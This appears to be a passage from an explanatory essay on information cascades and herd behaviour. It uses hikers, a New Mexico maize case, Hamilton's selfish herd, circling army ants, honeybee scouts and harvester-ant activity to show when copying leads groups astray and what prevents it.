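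One possible real case is a New Mexico village where 84 growers could plant a new hybrid maize that yielded three times as much as the old kind. None grew it in 1945, and 60% did by 1947, but only 3% did in 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. This fits a cascade that broke when new information arrived, but the growers may simply have tried the maize and disliked it.

A sign that is there from the start can also make the group less accurate. If it were slightly more reliable than a memory, say right 68% of the time, the first hiker would follow it whatever he remembered, and so would everyone else. The group would then be right 68% of the time instead of 71%. A well-informed leader who goes first can do the same harm. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from copying the senior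 ones.

Having more options can also help, because people's choices then reveal more about what they know. A farmer who can plant any share of his land with a new seed reveals more about how confident he is than one who can only adopt or reject it. But a few extra options may not be enough. Suppose that farmers can plant none, half or all of their land with the new seed, that their information is right 70% of the time, and that a mistake twice as large costs four times as much. The first farmer does best to plant half of his land, whatever his information suggests, so everyone copies him and nobody learns anything. In the 2021 review's calculations, adding two more options cuts the typical error by more than half. If people's information is right only 51% of the time, though, even 49 options are no better than three.

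If people can see each other's reasons as well as their choices, evidence accumulates and the group almost certainly settles on the right answer in the end. A group can get much of the same benefit if some members decide before seeing anyone else's choice, as in a secret ballot.

Differing preferences can also break a cascade. Suppose one hiker prefers the right-hand path for its better view, and the hikers behind her know this. If everyone so far has gone left but she remembers right, the odds favour left by only 5 to 4, and she may go right for the view. If she remembers left, the odds favour left by 5 to 1, and she goes left despite the view. The hikers behind her can therefore infer what she remembers from her choice and use that information. If they didn't know her preference, they couldn't tell whether she went right because of the view or because of her memory. So a member whose goal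 differs slightly from the group's can help the others reach theirs.

### Hamilton's selfish herd

Animals can also crowd together because their interests conflict. W. D. Hamilton explained how in his 1971 paper *Geometry for the Selfish Herd*. He imagined frogs sitting around the edge of a pond where a snake lives. The snake surfaces at a random point on the edge and eats the nearest frog, so a frog's risk depends on how much of the edge is closer to it than to any other frog.

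Suppose ten frogs sit one metre apart around the ten-metre edge of a pond, and a predator appears at a random point on the edge and eats the nearest frog. Each frog is the nearest one to one metre of the edge, so each has a 10% chance of being eaten. If one frog jumps to the middle of a gap between two others on the far side, it is nearest to only half a metre, and its risk falls to 5%. The risk to its two new neighbours also falls, to 7.5% each. But its two old neighbours now have a two-metre gap between them, and their risk rises to 15% each.

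The snake still eats one frog, so the jump only moves the risk from some frogs to others. The frogs left exposed will jump too, and soon all of them are in a heap. None of this helps the group, and if a heap is easier for a predator to find, every frog may end up worse off.

In 2012, Andrew King and colleagues reported on a flock of sheep fitted with satellite trackers. When a trained dog approached, each sheep ran towards the centre of the flock, as Hamilton's theory predicts. The dog could move the flock together because each sheep was trying to keep other sheep between itself and the dog.

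A frog jumps into a gap between other frogs because they might be eaten instead of it, not because it is ignoring what it knows. A hiker follows others only because they might know the way. Better information would therefore get the hikers to the hut, but the frogs would still crowd together as long as crowding made them safer.

### Army ants that walk in circles

Army ants show that copying can be fatal even among close relatives with almost no conflict of interest. They are nearly blind and follow a chemical trail, which each ant strengthens as she walks. If some ants lose contact with the rest of the raid and their trail loops back on itself, they can walk in a circle until they die. The naturalist William Beebe described a circle in Guyana over 350 metres around. Each ant took about two and a half hours to complete it, and the column kept going for two days as more and more ants died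 along the route. In 1944, the psychologist T. C. Schneirla published a detailed study of a smaller case in Panama.

Ants that follow one another's trail in a circle help neither themselves nor the colony. The circle differs somewhat from a cascade, because the ants have no private information about the way home to ignore. It is also harder to break, because each ant strengthens the trail for those behind her. When hikers follow one another's footprints, later footprints add no evidence about the right path.

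Natural selection has presumably kept the habit of following trails because it nearly always works. An army ant that left the trail to explore would usually get lost. Deadly circles seem to be rare in forests, where uneven ground tends to break them up, and are more likely on smooth surfaces such as pavements.

### Honeybee scouts that check for themselves

When a honeybee colony outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers. They cluster on a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. The whole swarm benefits from finding a good one, since a colony in a small or draughty hole may not survive the winter.

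When a honeybee scout finds a suitable nest hole, she returns to the swarm and dances to indicate its direction and distance. She repeats the dance more times for a better site. Other scouts follow the dance and fly to the site, but they inspect it themselves before deciding whether to dance for it. Each scout also dances less after each trip and eventually stops, so support for a poor site dies out unless new scouts keep judging it worth advertising. Once 20 or 30 scouts are at the same site, they start preparing the swarm to leave.

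Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman tested how well this works on an island off the coast of Maine that has few natural nest sites. They offered swarms five nest boxes, one the right size and four too small to be ideal. In four of five trials, the swarm chose the best box. Five trials is a small sample, but a swarm choosing at random would do this well less than 1% of the time.

Seeley later worked with Christian List and Christian Elsholtz on a computer model that shows why scouts need to inspect sites themselves. The simulated swarms chose well when scouts relied on each other to find sites but judged quality for themselves. If scouts copied the dances they saw without judging the sites, the swarm could quickly agree on a poor one, and if they ignored the dances, the swarm took too long to agree on any site.

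The bees therefore use several of the remedies for cascades. The length of a dance conveys more information than a yes or no. Each scout also inspects a site before she dances for it, so every supporter has independent information about the site, and scouts can do this without understanding why it works.

### Harvester ants that rest when others are busy

Ants often become active because their neighbours are, as when a returning forager gets others to go out for food. Biologists call this social contagion. Unchecked, it might lead a whole colony to rush into the same task. *Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating mass behaviors* (Porfiri, De Lellis and colleagues, 2024) proposes that harvester ants also respond in the opposite way, so that an active ant becomes more likely to stop when she meets other active ants.

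The researchers used 16 videos, each 30 seconds long, of laboratory colonies with about 40 to 400 workers. They tracked every visible ant and counted her as active if she moved more than three millimetres. In a colony twice as large, each ant had about 39% more close encounters. If social contagion alone determined activity, ants in larger colonies should have been more active, but the average distance an ant walked did not depend on colony size.

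The model assumes that the number of ants that stop after meeting an active nestmate balances the number that start moving again on their own. If so, the share of active ants should fall with the square root of the number of encounters per ant. The formula predicts about 58 active ants in a colony of 100 (58%) and 98 in a colony of 200 (49%). The videos roughly matched its predictions.

This evidence is indirect, because the team inferred the response from the totals and did not show that individual ants stopped because they had met others. The share of active ants might have been smaller in larger colonies simply because there was less work per ant. The researchers say future work needs to identify the mechanism.

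Ants may still copy one another despite this finding. A follow-up, *Socially driven negative feedback regulates activity and energy use in ant colonies*, treats both kinds of contagion as acting at once, with one making ants active and the other making them stop. Some ant species alternate between rest and bursts of activity that spread through the nest. In a 2026 model by Napoli, Garnier and Porfiri, a single moving ant can set off such a burst. According to NYU Tandon's *Ready, Set, March*, nobody has yet tested whether real colonies are close to the threshold at which this happens.

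### When copying leads a group astray

Cascades are most likely when people choose one after another from a few options, can see what others did but not why, and have no easy way to check for themselves. They are more often wrong when each person's information is poor. They are less likely when people start with independent judgements, or when some of them later learn something new and act on it.

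Herd behaviour can occur even when everyone has the same goal. The hikers all want to reach the hut, and the circling army ants would all benefit from breaking the circle. A shared goal may even make copying more tempting, because it makes other people's choices more relevant. For example, a hiker has no reason to follow someone going to a different hut.

Whether agents can think does not determine whether they herd either. The hikers copy each other onto the wrong path because they reason correctly about each other's choices. A honeybee scout has only about a million neurons, but it avoids this mistake by following a simple routine. People can use their intelligence to design a secret ballot or to ask the person ahead why he went left, but only if they realise they need to. Forcing the hikers to stay together would not help them choose the right path. If the leader relied on his own memory,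 they would all get lost one time in three, slightly more often than if they had copied each other freely.
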